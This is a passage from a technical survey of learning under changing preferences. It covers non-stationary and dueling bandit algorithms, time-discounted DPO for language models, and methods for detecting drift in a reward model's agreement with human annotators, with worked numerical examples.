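Wei and Luo's theorem gives regret of order min{√(ST), V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T}, up to logarithmic factors, when neither S nor V is known. For linear rewards, this was a large improvement on earlier methods with a fixed window, discount factor or restart interval, which achieved S^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when given S.

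### Thresholds out of reach

Wei and Luo published no experiments. In their 2024 critique, Gerogiannis and colleagues substituted numbers into the tests and found that the thresholds are far too high for any ordinary horizon. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever measure a difference greater than 1. With a million rounds and ρ(t) = 1/√t, the smallest value that Wei and Luo's assumptions allow, the threshold of Test 1 is at least

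54 × (log₂ T + 1) × log T / √T ≈ 15.6

and the threshold of Test 2 is a third of that, about 5.2. Neither test can fire, however drastically the reward function changes.

Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that both thresholds can be reached only if the horizon is at least 1.24 billion rounds, a figure determined by Test 1. By the same formula, Test 2's threshold can be reached at about 80 million rounds, but Test 2 doesn't detect improvements in neglected options. Both figures assume a δ close to 1, which would make the tests worthless, and a change that spans the full range of rewards. If the differences the tests measure can be at most 0.1, the minimum horizon for reaching both thresholds rises to about 313 billion rounds. For a bandit with two options and the settings Wei and Luo propose, it is 143 billion.

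A tutor that collects a thousand ratings a day would need about 390,000 years to reach 143 billion. A service with a billion ratings a day would need 143 days, so the tests could trigger at that scale. But the regret bound would still be uninformative, because with its constants and logarithms written out, it exceeds T, the most that any learner can lose, for all horizons up to 4 × 10^14 rounds. The service would need about 1,100 years to collect that many ratings.

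If the tests never fire, MASTER is just a learner that starts new copies at random times. A developer could lower the thresholds, as experimenters do with the GLR test, and the tuned version might work well. But it would lose Wei and Luo's guarantee, which is the main reason to prefer MASTER to a simpler detector.

### A reported error in the proof

The proof behind the guarantee is also in dispute. Gerogiannis and colleagues' October 2026 paper on DAL cites an error in MASTER's regret analysis and therefore uses MASTER only as an experimental baseline. *DARLING*, an earlier paper by Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), traces the error to Lemma 17, which bounds how much the learner can lose before a copy of the right length starts and exposes an improvement.

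At the start of a block, MASTER decides at random whether to schedule a copy in each slot. The proof counts the slots that pass before the first scheduled copy, treating the decisions as independent and the chance of scheduling a copy as ρ(b)/ρ(m). However, it counts only slots that come up while the block is still running, and a block ends early if a copy exposes a change, so its end depends on those decisions. Gerogiannis and colleagues object that, given that the block is still running, the chance is no longer ρ(b)/ρ(m) and the decisions are no longer independent. They add that dropping this condition doesn't help, because after an early end the next block's slots start in different rounds.

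They doubt the proof can be repaired easily, but they have not shown the bound to be false. The objection may also be less serious than it looks. Whether a block is still running in a given round depends on the tosses for earlier slots, not on the toss for a slot that starts in that round. A proof that revealed each toss only when its slot came up could perhaps treat that toss as independent of everything before it. Such a proof would also have to handle the lemma's other conditions carefully, so it seems safest to regard MASTER's guarantee as unproved unless a full repair is available.

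AdSwitch also achieves the optimal rate for unknown drift, with a proof that does not depend on MASTER. For linear rewards with d features, Gerogiannis and colleagues cite another prior-free method, by Hong, Li and Tewari, with regret of order d√(ST).

### Counting only the changes that matter

AdSwitch's guarantee depends on S, which includes changes that make no difference to what the learner should do. Suk and Kpotufe proposed a stricter count. With K options, they call an option unsafe once there is an interval, from round s₁ to round s₂, over which

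total regret of always playing that option ≥ √(K × (s₂ − s₁))

An option becomes unsafe once playing it throughout some interval would have incurred about as much regret as a learner would expect from an ordinary bandit problem of that length. A significant shift occurs when every option has become unsafe since the previous significant shift. Until then, the learner could have kept playing at least one option without much loss, so it does not need to start again.

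Suppose that the student asks 10,000 questions. She always rates concise answers 0.7. She usually rates Socratic answers 0.6, but rates them 0.8 during one spell of 50 questions in every 500. The best style therefore changes 40 times, twice for each of the 20 spells. A tutor that always gives concise answers loses only 0.1 × 50 = 5 per spell, or 100 in total. The concise style would become unsafe at a loss of about 10 within a single spell, or about 140 over all 10,000 questions. Its loss also stays below the limit on every interval of intermediate length, so there is no significant shift.

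| Measure of change | Value | Rate, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes (S) | 40 | 640 |
| Variation budget (V) | 8 | 930 |
| Significant shifts | 0 | 140 |

Trying to follow these changes would be pointless for the tutor, because the GLR test needs about 240 labels to detect a shift of 0.2, and the spell is long over by then. The student may still mind getting the wrong kind of answer 1,000 times. The definition identifies changes that a learner can safely ignore, but the user may not consider all of them trivial.

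A slow change can be significant. The concise style declines over 600 steps, and the step-by-step style overtakes it after 300. The step-by-step style is unsafe almost from the start because of its initial shortfall. The concise style becomes unsafe about 200 rounds after the crossing, when its accumulated loss reaches 20. Both styles are then unsafe, so the 600 changes count as one significant shift.

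Suk and Kpotufe's method, META, plays at random among the options it has not dropped. It drops an option if another has beaten it by too much in total over some interval, and it restarts when none are left. At random times it replays dropped options for periods of various lengths, on a schedule like those of AdSwitch and MASTER. Because META compares options with each other instead of testing each one for a change, it ignores changes in reward that all options share. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order √(KT) × √(number of significant shifts + 1) and also satisfies the optimal rate for V.

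Those factors are large here too. With two options, a million rounds and no significant shift, the main theorem's factor of log³ T alone raises the bound to 3.7 million, which is more than the learner can lose. A refined version lowers it to about 54,000, still leaving out an unspecified constant. META's guarantee is better evidence that adaptation is possible in principle than that it works over a real assistant's lifetime.

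META also needs a fixed list of options, but an assistant can write endlessly many answers. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) extends the idea to infinitely many options. The definition of a significant shift has to change, because there may always be a safe option that the learner has never sampled.

### The price of not knowing

Even the best prior-free method loses some performance. Zhang calculated the loss for noise-free rewards, using the monitoring tradeoff described earlier. With two options and a million rounds, a learner that knows the rewards are fixed can try each option once and then commit, for a regret of at most about 2. A learner that knows only that V is at most 1 can limit its regret to the order of 1,400.

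A learner without either piece of information must choose how much to monitor. If it accepts a regret of 20 in a fixed world, its worst-case regret after a hidden improvement of the largest size is of order 13,000. Both figures are about ten times the informed learners' regret. Zhang proved that, in at least one case, any single learner's regret must be at least of order (T/K)^(1/4) times that of the informed learners. This factor is about 27 here, ignoring constants, and it grows with the horizon.

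This is consistent with the guarantees of AdSwitch and META, which concern the worst case with noisy ratings. In that case, regret is of order √T even when the reward function is fixed, so monitoring that adds another √T leaves the order unchanged. The added regret becomes noticeable in easier problems, such as tracking a student whose preferences are clear and stable.

Different assumptions can reduce the regret added by not knowing the amount of drift. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (Rumi, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem in which each decision is a list of d numbers of any size and the loss is a weighted sum of them. Its method achieves regret of the optimal order √(d(S+1)T), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing S, which here is the number of times the reference player's decision changes. The method runs several copies of a learner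 with different settings, picks one at random each round and gives the feedback only to that copy.

The badly tuned copies do little harm in this problem, though they would normally ruin the result, as in other schemes that use one bandit to choose among several. Here, a decision of all zeros incurs no loss, and every copy is guaranteed to do at most a constant amount worse than that. An assistant that has to show one of several answers has no such harmless choice, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

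For a finite set of options, what a learner can guarantee also depends on whether the changes respond to its choices. Suk and Kpotufe's guarantee assumes that the sequence of reward functions is fixed in advance. Rumi and colleagues cite a proof by Marinov and Zimmert that, with a finite set of policies, no learner can guarantee the √((S+1)T) rate for unknown S against an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices. Suk and Kpotufe's guarantee also doesn't cover a student whose tastes respond to the tutor's answers, even though she is not an adversary.

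## Tracking preferences from comparisons

The tracking methods described so far learn from ratings of single answers, but most reward models learn from choices between two answers. A bandit problem with this kind of feedback is called a dueling bandit. In each round, the learner picks two options and finds out which one the user prefers, but not by how much or whether either was any good.

Regret needs a new definition because the learner never observes a reward. Most papers assume a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. An option's shortfall is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats it, minus one half. Suppose a student prefers concise answers to step-by-step ones 60% of the time and to Socratic ones 80% of the time. Step-by-step answers have a shortfall of 0.1 and Socratic answers 0.3. Strong regret is the average shortfall of the two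 options shown, and weak regret is the smaller of the two shortfalls. If the tutor shows a concise answer next to a Socratic one, its strong regret is 0.15 and its weak regret is zero.

Strong regret is zero only when the best option is shown twice, but comparing an option with itself gives no information. Weak regret suits a student who skims both answers and reads the better one, and strong regret is more suitable if the student has to read both.

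### What one comparison reveals

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p of preferring A to B is a logistic function of their reward difference. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and falls towards zero as the difference between them grows. This slope is also the statistical information that one comparison gives about the reward difference.

The table shows how this affects drift detection. In each row, A's lead over B falls by 0.5, and the last column gives the number of new comparisons the GLR test needs to detect the fall. These numbers use the earlier threshold of 19 and assume that old labels already give a precise estimate of the previous win rate.

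| A's lead before | A's win rate before | A's win rate after | New comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | about 630 |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | about 1,100 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 97.1% | about 6,200 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.6% | about 44,000 |

The reward function changes by the same amount in every row, but in the last row the new labels are almost the same as the old ones. Pairs with an obvious winner are therefore poor at revealing drift. This matters less for detecting when B overtakes A, because A's lead must first shrink to zero, where comparisons are most informative. But the evidence of a long decline in A's lead still comes mostly near the end of the decline.

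A developer can get earlier evidence by comparing both answers with a third answer of intermediate quality. If one answer leads the other by 4 and the third lies halfway between them, splitting the comparisons between the two closer pairs gives the same precision with about a third fewer labels than comparing the two answers directly. With a lead of 6, it takes less than a quarter as many labels. This works only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, so that the two smaller differences add up to the large one.

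### Tracking the Condorcet winner

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, gave the first dynamic regret guarantees for K options whose pairwise preferences may change in any way. Their method, DEX3.S, runs two copies of the Exp3 algorithm. Each copy chooses one of the two options to compare and receives a reward of 1 if its option wins and 0 if it loses. Both copies shift towards options that beat whatever the other is choosing, until both settle on the Condorcet winner. After each round, DEX3.S also adds a small share of the total weight to every option, which keeps a losing option's weight high enough to recover after preferences change.

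If the best option changes S times and the learner knows S, regret is of order √((S+1)KT), up to logarithmic factors. If the learner instead knows a variation budget V, defined here as the sum over rounds of the largest change in any pairwise probability, regret is of order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Saha and Gupta proved matching lower bounds. Both rates are the same as for ratings, although learning from comparisons may well worsen the constants.

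For this method, not knowing S does worsen the order of the regret bound, which becomes (S+1)√(KT). With six styles, 100,000 rounds and nine changes, the bound is about 7,700 instead of 2,400, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations with ten options, DEX3.S's regret grew with √T as predicted, but an older method with no guarantee against a moving best option did almost as well.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proposed a simpler method for weak regret, called Beat the Winner Reset. It works like a king-of-the-hill contest:

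1. Pick a random option as the incumbent and put the others in a queue.
2. Show the incumbent against the first challenger in the queue until one of them has ℓ wins.
3. Send the loser to the back of the queue and keep the winner as the incumbent.
4. If the incumbent won, make the next match longer. If the challenger won, go back to the shortest match length.

The match length depends on a counter c, which starts at 1 and rises by one with each match the incumbent wins. If Δ is the smallest margin by which a Condorcet winner beats a rival, the required number of wins is

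ℓ = (log(c(c + 1)) + 2) / (4Δ²) − ½, rounded up

For Δ = 0.1, the first match ends at 67 wins and the tenth at 168. Longer matches make it unlikely that a good incumbent ever loses by chance. An earlier method, Beat the Winner, differs only in lacking the reset in step 4, so its matches keep getting longer whoever wins. After many rounds of Beat the Winner, a newly preferred option would need to win a very long match to take over.

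Beat the Winner Reset needs to know neither T nor the number of changes. It does need Δ, which a developer is unlikely to know either. Kolpaczki and colleagues proved that the expected number of rounds without the best option on show is at most

21K(S + 1) log(K + T) / Δ²

This bound is loose. With six styles, a margin of 0.1 and a million rounds, it allows about 174,000 such rounds for each stretch between changes.

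### Monitoring at no cost

Forced exploration adds much less regret under the weak definition, which counts no regret as long as one of the two answers shown is the best one. The other answer can therefore always be used to test alternatives. Kolpaczki and colleagues built a second method, DETECT, on this idea. It runs an ordinary dueling bandit algorithm until it finds a likely Condorcet winner. Then it compares this option with each rival in turn and keeps a window of the latest results for each pair. Like M-UCB, it restarts if the two halves of a window differ by too much.

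These K − 1 windows are enough to catch any change of Condorcet winner. The new winner must beat the old one, which used to beat it, so the win rate for that pair has to cross 50%. Under strong regret, each of these probes would add to the loss. The old favourite's results alone would not be enough for the paper's third method, Monitored Dueling Bandits, which keeps a window for every pair of options (15 for six styles) and fills them by forced exploration.

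Both window methods require the horizon and the smallest change to detect as inputs. For a million rounds, DETECT's formula gives windows of about 1,230 comparisons if the smallest change is 0.6. If it is 0.2, the windows grow to about 11,000 comparisons, and filling them for five rivals would take about 55,000 rounds.

Kolpaczki and colleagues ran simulations and averaged the results over 500 random problems per setting. Beat the Winner Reset and DETECT had lower weak regret than Beat the Winner, whose losses after a change grew over time. Monitored Dueling Bandits had lower strong regret than DEX3.S. The simulations favoured change detection, though, because the changes were evenly spaced and one of the old winner's win rates always shifted by 0.6.

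### Changes that do not matter

Many changes in people's preferences don't affect which answer is best. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with three options. The first beats each of the others 55% of the time. The second always beats the third in odd rounds and loses to it in even rounds. The preferences change in every round, so V is about T, but a learner that shows the first option every time has no regret.

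ANACONDA shows random pairs of the options that still look good, and it drops and replays options much as META does. Its regret is of order K√((S+1)T), up to a factor of log³ T, where S is the number of times the Condorcet winner changes. The method does not need to know S in advance, and preference changes that leave the Condorcet winner the same do not add to S.

Ideally, an algorithm would also ignore changes in the winner that are too small or brief to matter, as META does for ratings by counting only significant shifts. Suk and Agarwal (2023) proved in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* that this is not always possible with comparisons.

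Their proof uses three options, such as showing a student proofs, worked examples or analogies. In each round, a coin toss decides between two sets of preferences. In one, the student always prefers proofs to analogies, and in the other, the reverse. In both, she slightly prefers the winner of that pair to worked examples, and slightly prefers worked examples to the loser. A tutor that always shows worked examples therefore loses almost nothing, so there is no significant shift.

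But the tutor cannot discover this from comparisons. Averaged over the coin tosses, every option beats every other exactly half the time, so all comparisons look like fair coin flips. The feedback would be the same if proofs or analogies were the safe choice instead. Any learner therefore has an expected regret of at least T/8 in one of these environments. A learner could find the safe choice from ratings, because the difference between two options' average ratings is also the difference between their regrets. Comparisons have this property only if the preferences are sufficiently orderly.

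Suk and Agarwal identify two conditions that make them so. Both assume that the options have a ranking in each round, and they apply whenever A ranks above B and B above C:

- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** A's margin over C is at least as large as the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C.
- **Stochastic triangle inequality:** A's margin over C is no larger than the other two margins combined.

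The example satisfies the first condition but violates the second, because the two tiny margins sum to less than the margin of a certain win. A second construction satisfies only the second condition and is just as hopeless for the learner, so neither condition is enough alone. If both hold, an algorithm by Suk and Agarwal achieves regret of order √(KT) × √(number of significant shifts + 1), again up to a factor of log³ T, without knowing the number of shifts.

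Kleine Buening and Saha note that both conditions hold in models where a symmetric, increasing curve turns reward differences into probabilities, including the Bradley–Terry model. They may not hold for a whole population, even if every individual is consistent. Suppose half the students rank worked examples first, proofs second and analogies third, while the other half rank proofs first, analogies second and worked examples third. Everyone prefers proofs to analogies, but worked examples win exactly half their comparisons with either. These are the pooled preferences from the proof, apart from the tiny margins.

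The proof also requires preferences to reverse at random throughout the horizon, which happens in few populations. If the Condorcet winner changes only rarely, ANACONDA's guarantee applies without either condition. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, show how to ignore many small changes of the winner if, in every round, one option does at least as well against each rival as any other option does. The remaining options may beat each other in a cycle. However, regret then grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T.

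### Why average win rates take longer to learn

A Condorcet winner need not exist. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no option usually beats both of the others. At least one option always has the highest Borda score, which is an option's average win rate against the others. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels from random pairs ranks answers by this score.

The drawback of the Borda score is that it counts results against weak opponents as much as results against strong ones, so the learner has to show answers nobody wants in order to measure it. A learner looking for the Condorcet winner can soon concentrate on a few strong contenders, and comparing those adds little regret.

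A rough calculation gives the resulting rate. Suppose that preferences are fixed for n rounds and the learner spends m of them on random pairs, at a loss of order m. Each of the K options then appears about m/K times, so its score has an error of about √(K/m). If the learner picks an option on this basis for the remaining rounds, it loses about n√(K/m). The sum

m + n√(K/m)

is smallest when m is of order K^(1/3)n^(2/3), and the regret is then of the same order. With S changes, the T rounds divide into S + 1 such problems, for a total of ((S+1)K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Suk and Agarwal proved that this is the best possible rate for Borda regret and gave a method that achieves it, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing S. An earlier guarantee by Saha and Gupta grew with T^(5/6).

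The table compares the rates for six options, a million rounds and nine changes of the kind that each guarantee counts.

| Changes counted | Count known? | Condition on preferences | Rate, without constants or logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Yes | Condorcet winner exists | 7,700 |
| Condorcet winner | No | Condorcet winner exists | 19,000 |
| Significant Condorcet shifts | No | Both ordering conditions | 7,700 |
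| Significant Borda shifts | No | None | 39,000 |

As with META, the log³ T factor makes the second and third guarantees vacuous at this horizon. The table is more useful for showing what each method can ignore than for predicting losses.

The Borda measure in the last row needs no ordering condition because each option has a single Borda score, much like a mean reward. It also counts some changes that the Condorcet measure ignores. In the example with proofs and analogies, worked examples always score about one sixth below the current Borda winner, so they are no longer a safe choice and the constant reversals count as significant.

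All these methods choose from a fixed list of options. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to decisions that vary continuously, and gives a general way to adapt existing guarantees for changing objectives to feedback from comparisons.

### Training on dated comparisons

Developers usually train on a stored dataset of comparisons that somebody else's system selected. There is no exploration to plan, and the only remaining problem is how much weight each label should get. For this they need to know when people made their choices. The time-dependent Bradley–Terry model adds the date t to the usual formula:

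P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, t) − r(B, t)))

Statisticians developed these models for tasks like ranking sports teams whose strength changes over time. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates such a model by averaging the results for each pair over neighbouring dates, giving closer dates more weight, and then fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the averages for each date. A setting called the bandwidth determines how far the averaging reaches, so choosing it involves the same tradeoff as choosing the length of a sliding window. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) uses the same smoothing but computes the scores faster.

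Son and colleagues applied the model to language models. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. For a comparison i, the reward difference is

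h(i) = τ × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

where π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the original model, and τ a scaling constant. DPO adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. NS-DPO does the same but discounts old comparisons. If T is the current time step and t(i) the step at which someone made the choice, it minimizes

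loss = − sum over i of γ^(T − t(i) − 1) × log(1 / (1 + e^−h(i)))

With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO. A variant, SW-DPO, replaces the discount with a sliding window of the last w steps.

### What the NS-DPO guarantee requires

The theorem for NS-DPO covers models in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is, up to normalization, a weighted sum of d features. The best weights may drift or jump in any way, as long as the total distance they move stays within a budget B that the developer knows. The discount factor is γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), as for discounted linear bandits. The theorem also requires the stored answers to cover all relevant combinations of features, and every time step to contribute a roughly constant number of labels. Many real datasets would fail the last condition because developers tend to collect labels in batches.

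Under these conditions, the trained model's expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order d√B × n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Without drift, the usual rate is n^(−1/2). Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times.

Even this slower improvement requires B to stay fixed as n grows. Each time step supplies a similar number of labels, so a larger n means a longer history. Under permanent drift, B grows with the length of the history, as V does, and the bound gets larger with more data. A developer can therefore rely on the bound if users' tastes moved a limited distance and then settled, but not if they keep changing.

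The flat ends of the logistic curve also affect the guarantee. Its drift term includes the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest over the range of possible reward differences. This ratio is about 14 if differences can reach 4, and about 100 if they can reach 6.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on an artificial problem with eight parameters and 20 comparisons in each of 100 time steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated steadily for the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO correctly predicted more than 80% of choices at step 101 for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did clearly worse. SW-DPO matched NS-DPO's final accuracy with a window of 33 steps, about as long as the final preferences had lasted, but needed more training. It did worse with longer windows that included outdated labels.

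The other experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023. One used survey questions on global issues and gradually moved the answers from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. It included only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for the methods that ignored dates. Neither is far above the 50% expected by chance. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the effect of the date by itself, made little difference.

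For sudden changes, Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 comparisons with one reward model, PairRM, up to a certain time step and with another, ArmoRM, from then on. They also varied the share of comparisons on which the two disagree from 50% to 100%. With γ = 0.95, it is possible to work out how much influence the new labels had:

| First step with new labels | Share of labels that are new | Share of total weight in NS-DPO |
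|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

New labels had most of the weight in every case, which probably explains why NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% even when all preferences had flipped. Ordinary DPO learned the old preferences when most labels were old. Across this test and a similar one that switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points. When no more than 70% of preferences had changed, the two methods performed about equally.

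NS-DPO also matched DPO when there was no drift, even though discounting with γ = 0.95 left the data only about as informative as 39 equally weighted time steps out of 100. Evidently that was still enough for this task. With a smaller dataset, unnecessary discounting could noticeably hurt performance.

The helpfulness and safety results look better than a developer could expect, because Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that uses the true date of the change. The formula gives about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. Someone with a real dataset would first have to find the date. A wide range of γ values worked well in the artificial problem, which suggests that a rough estimate might be enough.

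### Looking for drift in real labels

These experiments used only simulated drift, so the researchers knew when it began, how large it was and that nothing else changed. In real data, the people giving the labels and the questions they answer also vary.

Most related work since then has also simulated its drift. *PREFER* (2026), a method for summarizing product reviews to suit each reader, tracks a simulated reader whose interest moves from one aspect of a product to another, though its estimates lag behind the shift. *PEARL* (2026) inverts the preferences of 75% of simulated users over three training periods and then leaves them fixed. Its method's performance drops at first, as does that of the others, but it finishes 3.6 percentage points ahead of a method that does not explore. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants keep up with users whose preferences change after life events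 in a generated six-month calendar. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds time-dependent weights to DPO but applies them to the turns of a conversation, where a user may change her mind within minutes.

*What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025) is closer to a test on timestamped data. It trains a language model on pairs of items from users' interaction histories and requires a larger reward difference when the preferred item is more recent. By default, an interaction four times as old counts half as much. But the pairs are inferred from behaviour, and nobody compared the two items side by side.

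One large collection of dated comparisons comes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 of these votes, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Separate Bradley–Terry models fitted to groups of votes showed much stronger preferences when the votes were grouped by language than when they were grouped by hour. Grouping by hour gives little evidence about change over months, but the language result shows how easily a tracker could confuse a change in who votes with a change in voters' preferences. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. If more speakers of those languages began to vote, its overall score would fall even though nobody had changed their opinion.

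The dataset does not identify voters, so an analyst cannot check whether the same people changed their votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents long-term shifts in what Arena's visitors ask about, and shows in a simulation that such shifts can completely reorder a Bradley–Terry ranking when some models leave the site during the shift. Arena's votes therefore also contain virtual drift, which is not a reason to discount old votes.

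Recommender systems offer better evidence that real data go out of date quickly. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) trained a model on interactions from before 2022 and tested it on later ones. A standard measure of ranking quality fell by 3% after a week and by 8% after a month. These figures also combine changes in taste with changes in what was on offer. To separate the two, a developer would have to show the same people the same pairs of answers again after some months. This would take far fewer labels if the answers in each pair were nearly tied the first time.

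## Monitoring a reward model for drift

A developer can monitor a deployed reward model by regularly sending a few new comparisons to human annotators and recording a 1 when the model and the annotator disagree and a 0 when they agree. Data-stream researchers have built many detectors for a lasting rise in the average of such a sequence. This setting needs no forced exploration, because the developer can send annotators any pair of answers, including ones that users never see.

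### Labels needed to confirm a five-point fall

Suppose agreement falls from 70% to 65%. The starting level is realistic: the model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), trained on people's judgements of answers that drew on their personal history, predicted 72.8% of clear preferences. The developer wants a test with 5% significance (a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed) and 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing a fall of this size). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of labels needed both before and after the fall:

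(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that Netflix collected about 300 human-rated items a week to check a language model that judges short texts. At that rate, collecting 1,370 new labels takes 4.6 weeks, and at 50 a week it takes 27. If the developer has so many old labels that the 70% is practically certain, about 680 new ones are enough, which takes 2.3 weeks at the faster rate or 13.5 at the slower one. Detecting a fall of only two points requires about 8,400 old labels and 8,400 new ones, and collecting the new ones takes more than three years at the slower rate.

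These figures assume the test is run once, at a time chosen in advance. A team that repeats the test on every new batch of labels will get a false alarm on about one batch in twenty.

### DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), by Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, tracks the error rate p over all n labels since the last restart, along with its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, and then applies two limits:

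- **Warning:** p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min. Start storing new examples.
- **Drift:** p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min. Train a new model on the examples stored since the warning.

If the error rate drops back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial problems with 1,000 examples between changes. In one problem, the correct answers suddenly reversed, and DDM cut a neural network's final error from 49% to 2%. In another, the boundary between the classes moved in stages. There, DDM cut the network's error only from 23.3% to 22.5%, but it cut a decision tree's from 20.5% to 10.9%.

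The Page–Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM. As *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2013) describes it, the test adds up how far each observation exceeds the average so far, minus a tolerance δ:

m = sum of (x − average so far − δ)

It raises an alarm when m has risen more than λ above its lowest value.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent observations and considers ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

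√((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2)

it drops the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the parts, n is the size of the whole window, and δ is a confidence setting. The window grows while agreement is stable and shrinks after a change, so its average also serves as an estimate of current agreement. The survey's version of the formula sets the threshold lower by a factor of √2, which Hoeffding's inequality, the bound behind the method, does not justify.

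The next table shows roughly how many new labels each detector needs if agreement was 70% over the previous 10,000 labels and the observed rates match the true ones.

| Detector | Agreement falls to 65% | Agreement falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley (δ = 0.025, λ = 20) | 870 | 73 |
| DDM | 2,400 | 320 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.2) | 3,300 | 68 |

At 300 labels a week, the five-point fall takes 3 to 11 weeks to detect. ADWIN detects a collapse fastest but is slow to confirm a small change. DDM is slow to detect either because it averages the error rate over the whole history. If DDM has fewer than about 760 earlier labels, three standard deviations exceed five points, so the five-point fall could trigger an alarm only by chance.

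Page–Hinkley looks good here because its tolerance is half the size of a drop known in advance and the three detectors have different false-alarm rates. With these settings, Page–Hinkley would raise a false alarm about once every 19,000 labels. When *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial drift, Page–Hinkley was among the worst even after tuning. The test closest to a change in values swapped the labels of one class, so the same items got different answers. SEED, a relative of ADWIN, had an average rank of 1.1 for sudden swaps, compared with 7.1 for ADWIN, 9.9 for DDM and 10.1 for Page–Hinkley. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual.

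A slow decline is hard for all of these detectors to detect. If agreement falls steadily by five points a year and the developer collects 300 labels a week, ADWIN will typically need about 72 weeks to drop its first old labels. A single planned comparison of the first and second halves of the year would detect the decline about nine times in ten. An annual test therefore seems a useful addition to a continuous detector when drift is slow.

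### Why an alarm does not identify its cause

A fall from 70% to 65% can come about in very different ways:

| What changed | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| People reverse one judgement in eight | 70% | ⅞ × 70% + ⅛ × 30% = 65% |
| Clear-cut pairs become rarer | ½ × 80% + ½ × 60% = 70% | ¼ × 80% + ¾ × 60% = 65% |
| The mix of two annotator groups shifts | ⅔ × 75% + ⅓ × 60% = 70% | ⅓ × 75% + ⅔ × 60% = 65% |
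| Annotators start guessing a quarter of the time | 70% | ¾ × 70% + ¼ × 50% = 65% |

People's values have changed only in the first row. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, describes the connection between a model's loss and real drift as vague, and advises against relying on loss alone for monitoring.

The developer's own work can cause the case in the second row. Developers use the reward model to train the assistant further, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that this gradually produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The reward model's scores may then become less accurate or easier to exploit. If the new answers are more similar in quality, pairs of them become harder to judge. Cossu and colleagues distinguish two forms of virtual drift that fit this case. In zoom-in drift,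 the inputs concentrate in a region that the old data covered only thinly, and in expansionary drift they move into a region it did not cover at all.

The right response depends on the cause, since the old labels stay valid if only the assistant's answers have changed.

### Separating values, inputs and annotators

A developer can separate these causes by holding some things constant. The design has three parts:

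1. **A fixed set of old comparisons.** Annotators regularly judge the same prompts with the same stored answers. The deployed model's choices on this set never change, so any fall in agreement must come from the people.
2. **A constant panel.** Some annotators stay on and judge both old and new comparisons, while newcomers judge the same new ones.
3. **Quick repeats.** Panel members judge some old comparisons twice within a few days, too soon for their values to have changed much. This measures how consistent they are.

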